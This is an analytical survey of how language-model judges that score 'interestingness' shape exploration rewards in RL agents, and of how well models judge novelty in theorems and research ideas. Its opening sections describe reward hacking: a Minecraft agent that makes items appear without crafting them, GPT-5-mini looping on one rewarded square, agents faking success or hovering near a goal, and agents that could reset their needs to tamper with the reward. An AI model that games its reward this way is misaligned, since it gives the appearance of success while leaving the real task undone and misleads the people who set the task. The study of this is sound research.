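Dharna and colleagues take the first view, calling it a familiar kind of reward hacking by a much more competent agent. They also describe a case that supports this reading. OpenAI researchers trained a Minecraft agent to imitate human players, then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent learned to click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory at the right moment, which made the item appear without being crafted. The reward function counted the item even though the agent couldn't use it. The setup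 had a flawed detector and an agent with a head start from human data, but no judge or interest reward.

Language models can exploit a reward without being trained on it. In a simple boat-racing world, Çağatan and Zhao found that GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one square that gave a reward, and stopped going round the course. They hadn't told the model to complete laps, so this is weaker evidence than the Minecraft case. Stating the goal helped another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Its hidden score, which measures real progress, rose from −9.06 to 21.96, out of about 45.

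So competence from any source can expose a bad success test. But the reworded prompt also produced a capable agent, and that agent went looking for the real Oracle. So the interest reward seems to have influenced which solution the agent found as well as whether it found one.

D'Oro's general claim is also true as a matter of arithmetic, even though the Oracle case is a poor example of it. Suppose a designer trains a chatbot with one reward for brevity and another for courtesy. A curt, correct answer scores 10 for brevity and 2 for courtesy. A long, gracious, correct answer scores 2 and 10. A short, polite refusal to help scores 8 and 8. Either reward by itself leads to a correct answer, but the refusal has the highest sum, with 16 against 12. Here the combination changes which behaviour is best, and testing each reward separately wouldn't reveal the problem. (Both rewards do overrate the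 refusal, so neither is faultless.)

A small extra reward can have the same effect on an otherwise correct one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that waits in state 1, passes through an unpleasant state 2 and reaches its goal in state 3, before starting again. State 1 pays 0, state 2 pays −1 and state 3 pays $M$, and the agent gets out of state 1 with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each attempt. The best policy earns an average of

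$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

per step, which is about 0.97 when $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. Now add a bonus of 2 for being in state 2, as a judge might if it saw that state 2 leads to the goal. State 2 appears to pay 1, slightly more than the average for completing the whole cycle. The agent stays there for good and really earns −1 per step.

This is much closer to hovering at a chest than to hallucinating an Oracle. In the Oracle task, success was weighted so heavily that the interest reward could hardly change what was worth doing, but it did change what the agent could discover. The case therefore supports a narrower claim than D'Oro's: a reward that looks harmless with a weak agent may not stay harmless when a second reward makes the agent stronger. This is still a useful warning for designers, who often test rewards one at a time.

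D'Oro suspects that chatbots are at risk too, since developers often train them on several rewards that may conflict. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of such training, gives this concern some support, warning that naively adding an intrinsic reward to the task objective can distort what the model learns. The survey notes that most methods fix the balance between the two in advance, and it suggests an older remedy that uses one policy to explore and a separate one to pursue the task.

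### Later tests

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have rerun the Oracle experiment to see whether agents use the same trick again. The closest is a 2024 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They noted that agents could exploit the faulty success test, but kept it because the task is still hard and rarely gives a reward. Their best method did well on the task, though not as well as Motif, and they don't report how many of the successes were hallucinations.

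More recent work bears on the question only indirectly. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, use Motif as a baseline for planning tasks and find that their own method carries over better to new tasks. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) studies tampering by agents trained on a task reward plus an intrinsic reward, but the intrinsic reward comes from an automated search over formulas rather than from a judge. The agent has four needs, such as seeing or picking up objects, and is rewarded when the weighted total of their squares falls. These rewards cancel over an episode much as potentials do, so if all the weights are positive, the agent can never earn more than the starting value of that total. But an agent that could reset its needs to zero would earn that full amount in a single step.

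## The hand-built oracle as an upper bound

When an agent guided by a judge does badly, the judge may have given bad answers, or the rest of the method may have failed to use good ones. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by training the same agent with a hand-built oracle in the judge's place. The oracle uses the simulator's true state or its list of tasks, so it never misreads a picture. The difference in results between the two agents is the oracle gap. OMNI and SENSEI both include this comparison, and Sancaktar and colleagues present their oracle version as an upper bound on how well SENSEI could perform without the noise in GPT-4's answers.

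### The two rules

OMNI's oracle is a fixed list of interesting tasks. Tasks on the list get a weight of 1.0 and all others get 0.001, the same weight as a task that the judge labels boring. For Crafter, Zhang and colleagues removed the need to survive and listed the 15 of the game's 22 tasks that had nothing to do with survival. They then made the 90 dull tasks by adding numbers to those 15. The oracle's labels can hardly be wrong in Crafter, because the researchers built the rest of the task set around its list.

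OMNI's second test environment, BabyAI, is a grid of four small rooms containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. There are four kinds of instruction: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, or put one object next to another. A task is a sequence of one to five instructions, which gives $4+16+64+256+1{,}024=1{,}364$ tasks. The oracle counts only the four single-instruction tasks as interesting. Zhang and colleagues reason that an agent should learn these first. They accept that a more skilled agent would eventually move on to longer tasks, but the oracle would still classify those as boring.

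SENSEI's oracle checks the state of the simulated desk and classifies a scene as interesting if any of these conditions holds:

- An object is moving. The ball counts only if the gripper is close to it, because it can roll without friction.
- The drawer is open.
- The gripper is very close to the handle of the drawer or the sliding cabinet, even if neither is moving yet.
- The gripper is almost touching one of the two blocks, even if the block isn't moving yet.
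- The blocks are stacked.

According to the researchers, these conditions essentially cover the range of Robodesk's tasks, but only loosely. A gripper resting beside a handle counts as interesting for as long as it stays there, and so does a scene with an open drawer, whatever the arm does next. An agent trained only to satisfy this rule could open the drawer a little and then do nothing for the rest of the episode, so the oracle also has a relevance gap.

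The two oracles also replace different parts of their systems. OMNI's weights directly affect which task the agent practises next, and the agent still earns its reward by completing that task. SENSEI's oracle labels pairs of pictures, and the researchers fit a reward network to the labels, just as they do with GPT-4's answers. SENSEI's agent therefore receives only a network's approximation of the oracle's judgement.

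### OMNI's near-match

In the main Crafter test, Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 100 million steps and repeated every experiment ten times. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. They also ran two harder versions for 30 million steps. One added compound tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, which the oracle counted as dull. The other added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". In that version, the oracle counted all six wordings of each original task as interesting, which raised the number of interesting tasks to 90.

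The table gives the median results, leaving out the 1,023 tasks that were out of reach.

| Version of Crafter | How the agent's tasks were chosen | Interesting tasks learned | All tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main | At random | 3 of 15 | 4 | 10% |
| Main | Learning progress | 9 of 15 | 55 | 52% |
| Main | Learning progress and judge | 14 of 15 | 82 | 78% |
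| Compounds | At random | 3 of 15 | 6 | 10% |
| Compounds | Learning progress | 9 of 15 | 67 | 40% |
| Compounds | Learning progress and judge | 11 of 15 | 96 | 59% |
| Compounds | Learning progress and oracle | 11 of 15 | 101 | 62% |
| Synonyms | At random | 20 of 90 | 80 | 14% |
| Synonyms | Learning progress | 53 of 90 | 302 | 43% |
| Synonyms | Learning progress and judge | 66 of 90 | 307 | 56% |
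| Synonyms | Learning progress and judge, revised prompt | 66 of 90 | 393 | 62% |
| Synonyms | Learning progress and oracle | 66 of 90 | 389 | 62% |

BabyAI was much harder. Agents learned one task when they practised at random, four with learning progress and eight with the judge, which was GPT-4 in this environment. Their average success rates over all 1,364 tasks were 0.47%, 0.59% and 0.75%, respectively.

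In the main Crafter test and in BabyAI, the judge's results were very close to the oracle's. The researchers compared the two at four points in training with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all 20 runs together and checks whether one method's runs rank higher than chance would explain. All but one of the p-values were above 0.05. Two measures, two environments and four points in training make at least 16 comparisons, so chance would produce about one result below 0.05 even if the methods were equally good.

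But the methods could also differ by too little for ten runs each to detect. If the true gap were one standard deviation of the results from run to run, a test of this size would miss it nearly half the time. To show that two methods are practically equal, researchers would have to decide how large a gap matters and then show that the data rule out anything larger. The count of interesting tasks in the main Crafter test is especially unlikely to reveal a gap, because the agent with the judge learned 14 of the 15, so the oracle could be ahead by one task at most.

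The harder versions are more informative. With compound tasks, average success on interesting tasks was 59% for the judge (95% confidence interval 56% to 60%) and 62% for the oracle (61% to 63%). The judge therefore seems to have been slightly worse, although it achieved about 86% of the oracle's improvement over learning progress alone.

With synonyms, the judge achieved 68% of the oracle's improvement in average success on interesting tasks, but only 6% of its improvement in the number of tasks learned, interesting or not. GPT-3 had classified "gather wood" as boring for an agent that could already collect wood, as most people probably would. But this agent received each task as an unordered set of words whose meanings it didn't know, so "gather wood" was an entirely new instruction to it.

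Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to different notions of interestingness. Their oracle was supposed to represent what people would find interesting, but here it represented what was useful for one particular agent to practise. The judge may have matched human opinion and still done worse than the oracle. When the researchers added to the prompt that the agent treated synonyms as completely different tasks, the gap disappeared.

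The intervals for the number of tasks learned are also better evidence of near-equality than a high p-value alone would be. They run from 376 to 397 with the revised prompt and from 380 to 393 with the oracle, so even their opposite ends differ by at most 17 tasks, or about 4%. But the researchers revised the prompt after investigating the gap, so the later match isn't an independent test of the judge.

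A near-match with the oracle doesn't require much judgement either. The researchers replaced GPT-3 with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each task description into a list of numbers, and a standard method for grouping similar lists. Tasks in the same group as one already chosen counted as boring. In the version with only numerical repeats, this replacement did about as well as GPT-3, which had matched the oracle. It did significantly worse than GPT-3 when compound tasks were added, probably because the longer descriptions looked more novel than they were. So the main Crafter result shows that GPT-3 could recognise repeats, which word similarity alone can also do.

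In BabyAI, the agents guided by the judge and the oracle did about equally well, even though the judge and the oracle applied different standards. The oracle had four interesting tasks, but the agent with the judge learned eight, so at least four of those were tasks the oracle classed as boring. GPT-4's prompt included examples in which a long task was interesting if it included an unfamiliar action, and one of those examples had five instructions.

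### SENSEI's remaining gap

In Robodesk, agents with the oracle's labels interacted with the objects more than agents with GPT-4's labels, though their preferences among the objects were similar. Sancaktar and colleagues tested two sets of GPT-4 labels, one based on two camera angles and one on the right-hand camera alone. Neither fully matched the oracle on the same starting pictures from Plan2Explore. On average, every version of SENSEI still interacted with the objects more than Plan2Explore did.

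The oracle version did even better when its starting pictures came from CEE-US, the explorer that had access to the objects' exact positions. The rule was unchanged, so the first oracle result was not an upper bound even for this oracle.

The researchers ran each version three times. Even if all three oracle runs had beaten all three GPT-4 runs, an exact two-sided rank test would give a p-value of 0.1, because 2 of the 20 possible arrangements are that extreme. The versions also used different weights on interest above the interest threshold. The weight was 0.1 for both GPT-4 versions, 0.05 for the oracle with Plan2Explore's pictures and 0.01 for the oracle with the richer ones. If the researchers chose the best settings for each version, that is a reasonable way to compare them at their best, but the gap also includes any difference in how well the tuning worked.

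The measure of success also favoured the oracle. The researchers counted an interaction when an object moved faster than a threshold or when a button, the drawer or the cabinet shifted by more than a fixed amount. The oracle's first condition is that an object is moving, so its labels favoured almost exactly these interactions.

GPT-4 was given still images, which could show a gripper touching a block but left it unclear whether the block was moving. A careful person would have had the same trouble. Some of the gap between GPT-4 and the oracle therefore comes from missing information, and better judgement of what is interesting wouldn't close that part.

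Sancaktar and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in GPT-4's answers and expect SENSEI to improve as vision-language models do. That is plausible for recognition errors, because the labels came from versions of GPT-4 released in April and May 2024, and current models would probably misread fewer of the pictures. But they would still need video, or at least two pictures in sequence, to see motion reliably.

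### What the bound applies to

Replacing the judge with an oracle removes errors of judgement, as measured against the oracle's own rule. In SENSEI, the fitting error, the limits of the starting pictures, the agent's errors in predicting its reward, and the gap between interest and the task all remain. The oracle's result is therefore an upper bound for the judge only within one particular system, and only if no judge could give more useful answers than the oracle. It isn't an upper bound on task success. In KeyChest, a faultless judge would still lead the agent to hover at the chest, so the judge could match the oracle's result while the chest stayed shut.

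A judge can also outperform the oracle if the researchers wrote a poor rule. SENSEI's oracle treats a fully open drawer and a gripper resting beside the drawer's handle as equally interesting. A judge that rated the open drawer higher could lead the agent to complete more tasks. In BabyAI, an agent that had mastered the four single instructions would benefit from a judge that recommended longer tasks, while the oracle would keep sending it back to the beginning. In that case, a negative oracle gap would mean that the researchers' list was out of date.

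An invented example shows how much a small oracle gap can leave out. A robot has to stack two blocks, and researchers train five agents:

| Agent | Task success | Loss from the row above | Main cause of the loss |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Earns the task reward | 92% | | |
| Earns a reward whenever the oracle's rule holds in the simulator | 71% | 21 points | The rule differs from the task |
| Earns a reward fitted to the oracle's labels on varied pictures | 64% | 7 points | Fitting error |
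| Earns a reward fitted to the oracle's labels on ordinary pictures | 52% | 12 points | Limits of the starting data |
| Earns a reward fitted to the judge's labels on ordinary pictures | 44% | 8 points | Errors of judgement |

If $S$ is an agent's rate of task success, the total shortfall is

$$S_{\text{task}}-S_{\text{judge}}=(S_{\text{task}}-S_{\text{rule}})+(S_{\text{rule}}-S_{\text{varied}})+(S_{\text{varied}}-S_{\text{ordinary}})+(S_{\text{ordinary}}-S_{\text{judge}}),$$

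or $48=21+7+12+8$. The last term is the oracle gap. Researchers who trained only the last two agents could truthfully report that the judge achieved 85% of the oracle's result. But a judge that agreed with the oracle on every pair would recover only 8 of the 48 points. Better pictures would recover more, and the largest loss would remain until someone changed what the reward measures.

The split depends on the order in which the researchers make the changes. If the judge's agent reached 50% with the varied pictures, the oracle gap would be 14 points, and moving to ordinary pictures would lower the score by only 6. This could happen if the varied pictures contained more complicated scenes, which the judge misread more often. Because the causes interact, there is no single way to divide the failure between them.

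The agent in the first row must also be able to learn. If the task reward is too rare, that agent will never stack the blocks and will be useless as a reference. The researchers might need to give it demonstrations or train it much longer, and the first loss would then include the value of that help. For a system like SENSEI, whose exploration prepares for later training, the best measure would be how well a new policy learned the task after each kind of exploration.

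SENSEI's published comparisons correspond to the last three rows, but they measure interactions instead of task success. OMNI doesn't fit a reward network to the judge's answers, so its oracle comparison includes neither the loss from fitting nor the loss from starting pictures.

Measuring the whole decomposition would take a lot of computation. If success varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 8-point oracle gap would have a standard error of about 8 points with three runs of each agent, and 2 points with fifty. At SENSEI's speed of about 7.5 steps per second on one processor, a million steps takes 37 hours, so 50 runs of all five agents would take more than 9,000 processor hours.

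### How the oracle helped the judge

An oracle gives the clearest comparison when it doesn't influence the judge, but SENSEI's oracle filtered the Robodesk pairs before GPT-4 saw them. Many random pairs would have shown two idle arms, making GPT-4's answers less useful. Without the filter, the gap between GPT-4 and the oracle could well be smaller, since even the oracle's labels on such pairs would add little. It could also be larger, since GPT-4 might report differences that aren't there. The prompt also helped GPT-4, because its list of interesting behaviour overlaps heavily with the oracle's conditions.

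The second filter kept only pairs on which the two camera views agreed, 69.7% of the total. Agreement says something about random errors. Suppose every pair has a right answer, GPT-4 must choose one of the two pictures, and each view is right with probability $p$, independently of the other. The views agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.697,$$

which gives $p\approx0.81$. When they agree, they are right $p^2/0.697$ of the time, or about 95%. On these assumptions, discarding the disagreements would cut the error rate from 19% to 5%.

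But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If GPT-4 consistently overrated an outstretched arm, it would give the same wrong answer for both views and the filter would keep it. The filter might even give such errors more influence by removing pairs on which one view was right. The actual answers also included "both" and "no clue", and came from two versions of GPT-4, so 81% is only a rough guide to the noise.

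Comparing GPT-4's answers with the oracle's on the same pairs would be a more direct check, and it wouldn't require training an agent. It would show which scenes GPT-4 got wrong, whereas the number of interactions shows only the combined effect after a million steps of exploration. Sancaktar and colleagues don't report this comparison.

For MiniHack, the researchers redrew the parts of the images that GPT-4 had trouble with. This is sensible in a working system, but it removes known errors before anyone can measure them. The researchers did not run an oracle comparison on MiniHack, and a later comparison using the altered images would understate how often GPT-4 misreads the original game.

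OMNI has a similar problem. The Crafter prompt gives GPT-3 three worked examples. In one, the agent can already collect wood, and the answers mark collecting two or three pieces as uninteresting. The researchers had created their uninteresting tasks by the same rule, so GPT-3 had to extend the example's pattern to other materials and larger numbers.

OMNI also uses the oracle's list of 15 tasks for one of its measures of success. An agent guided by the oracle practises these tasks, and the researchers then count how many it has learned. The oracle is therefore bound to score well on this measure, and so is a judge that agrees with it.

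Zhang and colleagues also report results for all tasks. In the main Crafter test, the agent with the judge learned about 68 dull tasks despite a heavy penalty on practising them, compared with about 46 for the agent that used learning progress alone. This may be because an agent that collects wood reliably can collect several pieces without much extra training. The difference is hard to explain by the choice of measure, so it is good evidence that the judge improved learning in Crafter, though it doesn't establish that the oracle's list was the best possible one.

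### Labelling again after a first round

Richer starting pictures helped SENSEI's oracle version, but they came from an explorer with information a robot wouldn't normally have. Sancaktar and colleagues propose using SENSEI itself to collect them. After a first round of exploration, the judge labels pictures from the agent's new experience, and the researchers fit a second reward function for the next round.

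They compared two generations of reward function in *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which the player trains creatures to fight. One goal is to win a badge by beating the leader of a gym. Only the second-generation reward distinguished the gym from a museum that doesn't matter for winning. In one battle, that reward fell as the player's creature suffered from poison, then rose sharply after the player beat the opposing trainer.

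These examples suggest that the second round supplied something the first lacked, most likely pictures from later in the game. An oracle with the first round's pictures might have had the same trouble, since no labelling rule can teach a network about a building missing from its training pictures. But without an oracle comparison in *Pokémon Red*, one can't tell how much of the original error came from missing pictures and how much from the judge.

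Sancaktar (2025), SENSEI's lead author, reported in a thread of posts that SENSEI won the game's first gym badge within two million steps, while Plan2Explore and an agent trained only on task rewards did not. SENSEI's agent also received task rewards in this test, so the badge shows that the combination worked but is weak evidence about the effect of the interest reward alone or of labelling again.

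Further rounds can also preserve an early mistake. If the first reward underrates Robodesk's sliding cabinet, the agent will visit it less often, and the next collection will contain fewer pictures of it. An oracle working from those pictures would have the same shortage. The oracle gap could then shrink over several rounds while both agents increasingly ignored the cabinet. SENSEI's uncertainty reward should reduce this risk, and researchers could reduce it further by adding pictures from an agent that doesn't follow the interest reward.

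### Where nobody can write the oracle

To write SENSEI's oracle, the researchers needed the positions and speeds of everything on the desk and a good idea of what the robot ought to do there. With the same information, they could have written a reward for opening the drawer. OMNI's Crafter oracle required a complete list of the tasks worth learning, which Zhang and colleagues could have given to the agent directly. They concede that such an oracle won't always be possible in more complicated settings and that writing one takes too much human work to scale.

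The third test environment, a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, has an unlimited number of possible tasks. GPT-4 proposed tasks in plain English and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. Here, a task counted as learned only if the agent succeeded at it more than 60% of the time. Over ten runs of a million steps each, the agent learned a median of 13 tasks. An agent that used learning progress to choose among randomly generated tasks learned 2, and one that practised random tasks learned none.

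There was no oracle, so it is hard to know how good 13 is. The random tasks could require up to ten kitchen states in sequence, and most were too difficult. GPT-4's proposals could be as simple as locating the coffee machine, which the agent completed as soon as the machine came into view. The result shows that GPT-4 could propose tasks the agent could learn, but not that they were more interesting than other tasks of similar difficulty. The researchers also tested each agent only on tasks that had already come up.

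The oracle results therefore come from settings where designers need the judge least. Applying them to open-ended settings assumes that the judge stays about as good when tasks become harder to classify. OMNI's tests give some reason for caution. The gap between the judge and the oracle was undetectable with numerical repeats and small with compounds, but with synonyms it was very large by one measure until the researchers rewrote the prompt.

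An agent's results might partly replace an oracle. In preliminary tests, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-3 and GPT-4 the agent's different success rates on tasks that were synonyms of each other. Both models gave a plausible explanation for the difference and reclassified the synonyms as interesting, without the researchers having to explain what was wrong. But the researchers had those success rates because they regularly tested the agent on every task in Crafter. With an unlimited number of tasks, most of the ones the judge had passed over would have no results.

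## How well models judge novelty and interest

When nobody can hand-build an oracle, researchers can still check a judge by comparing its choices with people's, waiting to see which ideas succeed, or running the experiment that an idea proposes. Most such tests concern theorems and research ideas, not a robot handling objects on a desk. But Sancaktar and colleagues didn't compare SENSEI's judge with people, so these tests are the closest evidence on whether a model's judgements of what is interesting resemble a person's. They measure the judge's accuracy before anyone trains a system to maximise its scores.

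### Theorems that mathematicians single out

Silvère Gangloff's study *What makes a theorem interesting?* uses Mathlib, a library of theorems with computer-checkable proofs. Mathlib's contributors record which theorems they consider important in three ways: they mark some as the main results of a file, link some from curated lists such as the "100 theorems", and refer to some by name, such as Fermat's little theorem. These three groups of theorems hardly overlap.

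The judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model from 2024. Gangloff showed it each statement without the theorem's name and asked how significant working mathematicians would consider the result, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. The score was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. The alternative to the judge was a weighted sum of measurable features, such as the size of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, and the longest chain of earlier results on which the theorem depends. The weights came from a regression fitted to the mathematicians' selections.

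Gangloff compared the two by a ranking measure called AUROC,

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr\big[s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big],$$

where $s$ is the score, $x^+$ is a random theorem that mathematicians singled out, and $x^-$ is a random theorem from the same subfield that they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Basis of the ranking | Marked as main result | On a curated list | Has a name |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
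| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later theorems use the result | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known once the theorem has a proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The judge prefers the marked theorem in 76% of pairs. Its comparison with the regression is unequal, because the regression learned from the mathematicians' selections and could use the proof, while the judge had neither. When Gangloff showed the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it matched the features on marked and named results and led by 0.045 on curated lists. Gangloff attributes that lead to the judge's knowledge of what mathematicians teach and survey, which no measurement of a proof can capture. Combining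 the judge with the features works better than using either alone, so each has information the other lacks.

An AUROC of 0.76 is less impressive for someone who has to pick a few theorems out of many. Only 3,205 of the 237,115 theorems carry the main-result mark, about one in 74. If the judge's scores followed bell curves of equal width for marked and unmarked theorems, about one in nine of its top 1% would be marked. That is more than eight times the rate for random picks, but eight out of nine choices would still be ones that no contributor marked. (Some of those may be interesting results that contributors overlooked.)

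Gangloff also tested how well the judge could identify which of a paper's results its authors had stated in the introduction. On preprints from 2010 to 2018, its AUROC was 0.669. It did slightly better on 1,418 papers posted after the model's release than on the older papers from the same fields, so it wasn't simply remembering famous papers. It was worse at predicting which results later papers would cite, with an AUROC of 0.591, compared with 0.625 using the authors' own emphasis and the type of result.

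The judge had more difficulty with close alternatives. Another language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 singled-out results, such as special cases and weaker versions. With the most trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the original first in 45% of groups, against 26% for a random choice. On definitions, which mathematicians value for what they make possible later, its AUROC was only 0.549. The result for variants matters most for interest rewards, because an agent mostly chooses between similar situations. A judge that can tell Fermat's little theorem from a routine lemma may still be poor at telling a useful new arrangement of cutlery from earlier, similar ones.

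### Scores for research ideas

Machine learning conferences publish many of their reviews, which gives researchers thousands of expert opinions on novelty. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, turned reviews from the ICLR conference into a benchmark, RINoBench. They used submissions from 2022 and 2023 and dropped papers whose reviewers' novelty scores differed by more than one point. A language model condensed each remaining paper into an idea. After further filtering, they had 1,381 ideas, each with a score from 1 (everything exists in earlier work) to 5 (highly innovative) and about 25 abstracts of related work. The model being tested reads the idea and the abstracts, then gives a score and its reasons.

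None of the seven models did well. GPT-5 came first with 17.2 out of 100 on the main measure, macro-F1, and no model correctly gave any idea a 1. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the five possible scores, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a score of 4, precision is the share of the model's 4s that match the reviewers' scores, and recall is the share of the reviewers' 4s that the model also scored 4.

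That is about what a judge would get without reading the ideas. Choosing each score with equal probability would give a macro-F1 of about 18.5 on the 277 test ideas. GPT-5's scores differed from the reviewers' by 0.93 points on average, while a judge that always answered 3 would differ by 0.86.

These figures mostly show that the models use the scale badly. A judge that scored every idea one point too high could rank them all correctly and still have a very low macro-F1. Since SENSEI and Motif use only comparisons, not scores, the result is weaker evidence against them than it first seems.

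The models' explanations were much better than their scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because language models both combined the reviewers' comments into one reference explanation and checked GPT-5's explanations against it.

Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, think models give good reasons but bad scores because they form a more accurate opinion while reasoning than they go on to express. They first tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The best had a macro-F1 of 17.1, and most answers were 3 or 4. They then had open models reason about an idea, stopped them at the end of the reasoning, and recorded the numbers in the network's last layer. A simple classifier, trained on 1,104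 ideas, predicted the reviewers' score from those numbers. Across nine models, this raised macro-F1 by an average of 22.30% over the best other method for each model. The highest macro-F1 was 25.2.

The method gives more balanced scores, but there is little evidence that an accurate judgement is hidden in the network. The classifier learned from reviewers' scores how often each score occurs, which alone would make it predict more 1s and 5s. When Schopf and colleagues read the network at the first token of the reasoning, macro-F1 averaged 20.0 across the nine models, compared with 22.3 at the end and 18.5 for guessing. The network therefore contains some usable information at the start of the reasoning, and the reasoning adds a little more.

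A judge's leniency also depends on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, rather than whether they can judge novelty. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 recognised every proposal that experts considered highly sound but caught only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6% of the weak ones but recognised only 74.4% of the sound ones.

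### Choosing between two ideas

Comparing ideas avoids the problem of scale, and judges can do it well when the ideas differ greatly in novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) collected reviewers' remarks about originality from ICLR 2026. An idea counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the paper was accepted and ranked in the top tenth of its area. The less novel ideas came either from rejected papers in the bottom tenth, with the opposite reviews, or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the research area and one attempt.

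The researchers tested six judges on single ideas and on pairs. For single ideas, the judges chose between novel and not novel. Claude Opus 4.6 had a macro-F1 of 80.5 when people had written all the ideas and 88.9 when the less novel ones were generated. The other five judges scored between 61 and 78. These scores are much higher than on RINoBench, but the task is much easier because it has only two possible answers and the ideas come from opposite ends of the conference's range of novelty. The novel papers also had high overall ratings from their reviewers, so a judge could do well here by recognising quality.

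When the judge compared pairs of ideas, its verdicts depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. One prompt said that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another didn't mention reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. On pairs that included a generated idea, leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of pairs. Ties counted as wrong, so part of the drop may come from ties. The finding doesn't depend on the labels being right, because two conflicting verdicts on the same pair can't both be correct.

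No single wording suited every judge. Removing the warning against trivial contributions made some judges better at judging single ideas and others worse. It made all six judges worse on pairs that included a generated idea. Klissarov and colleagues found the same sensitivity to wording in NetHack, but here it appears directly in the judges' answers.

Giving the judge five related abstracts from a literature search improved accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a right answer into a wrong one. In one, the judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after receiving papers on each concept separately, it dismissed the combination as a mixture of existing ingredients. Lowering the reasoning effort from high to low reduced accuracy by at most 7 points, and some judges improved.

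*LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two papers on similar topics reviewers had rated higher. Across 269 pairs, GPT-5 was right 82% of the time and the older GPT-4o 55%. In the pairs GPT-5 got wrong, the two papers' ratings differed by only 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5, so its mistakes were mainly on pairs that reviewers had rated almost equally.

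The papers date from 2024 and 2025 and their reviews are public, so GPT-5 may have been trained on some of them. The results for small models are harder to explain that way, since Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51% to 71% after training on 15,000 pairs that included none of the test papers. A model can apparently learn some of what reviewers like from examples. But these pairs tested overall rating, contribution and soundness, not novelty.

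Proposals are harder to judge than finished papers because there are no results to go by. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only the 92 pairs whose labels they felt strongly about. Estimated agreement among people was 77%, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing.

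*TASTE* and *LigBench* appear to conflict because they measure different things. Reviewers' ratings of a finished paper reflect how well the experiments worked and how careful the write-up is. A preference between two proposals depends on a guess about what will work and what would matter if it did. An interest reward has to pick promising situations before anyone knows where they lead, so it needs a judgement closer to a preference between proposals.

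### What later research took up

If experts' opinions are too noisy, one can wait and see which ideas catch on. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, had Llama 3.3 write 200 research ideas on ten topics in AI, as if the date were June 2023. For half of them, the model first retrieved earlier papers on the topic. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches. Each matching paper $p$ received an impact score

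$$h(p)=0.6\,\hat c(p)+0.4\,v(p),$$

where $\hat c(p)$ is its citation count, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $v(p)$ is 1 if it appeared at a top conference and 0 otherwise. An idea's score was the highest $h$ among its matches, or 0 if it had none.

The ideas written with retrieval averaged 0.297, and those written without it averaged 0.119. A separate judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the two groups almost equally for overall quality, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, and rated the ideas written without retrieval as more novel. Among the ideas written with retrieval, the judge's novelty rating had a correlation of −0.29 with the later score, while its feasibility rating had a correlation of +0.25. Among the hundred ideas written without retrieval, the novelty correlation was −0.14, which chance could easily explain.

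Jiang concludes that models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel, such as "holistic frameworks" too vague to match any paper. That may be right, but even a perfect judge's novelty ratings would show some negative correlation with the score, because ideas score higher when they resemble work that many people were about to do, and the most original ideas resemble nobody's work. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity.

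The dates cause a second problem. Llama 3.3's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so some of its successful predictions may repeat results it was trained on. The judge was released in 2025 and may have been trained on many of the matching papers. If so, it was correct to call those ideas unoriginal, at least by the time it judged them.

The score also measures impact rather crudely. The median for ideas written with retrieval was 0.403, and acceptance at a top conference alone contributes 0.4. For a typical idea, the score therefore seems to reflect little more than whether a similar paper got into a top conference, which is more likely on a crowded topic.

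Two other studies suggest that the conformity problem is smaller than it might be, because proposals that resemble later work are better on average. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. Experts who reviewed the work without knowing its source judged the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper to be the weakest, so an unmatched idea is more often weak than ahead of its time. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) trained a model to write proposals that resembled later papers, and experts preferred these to proposals from prompting alone.

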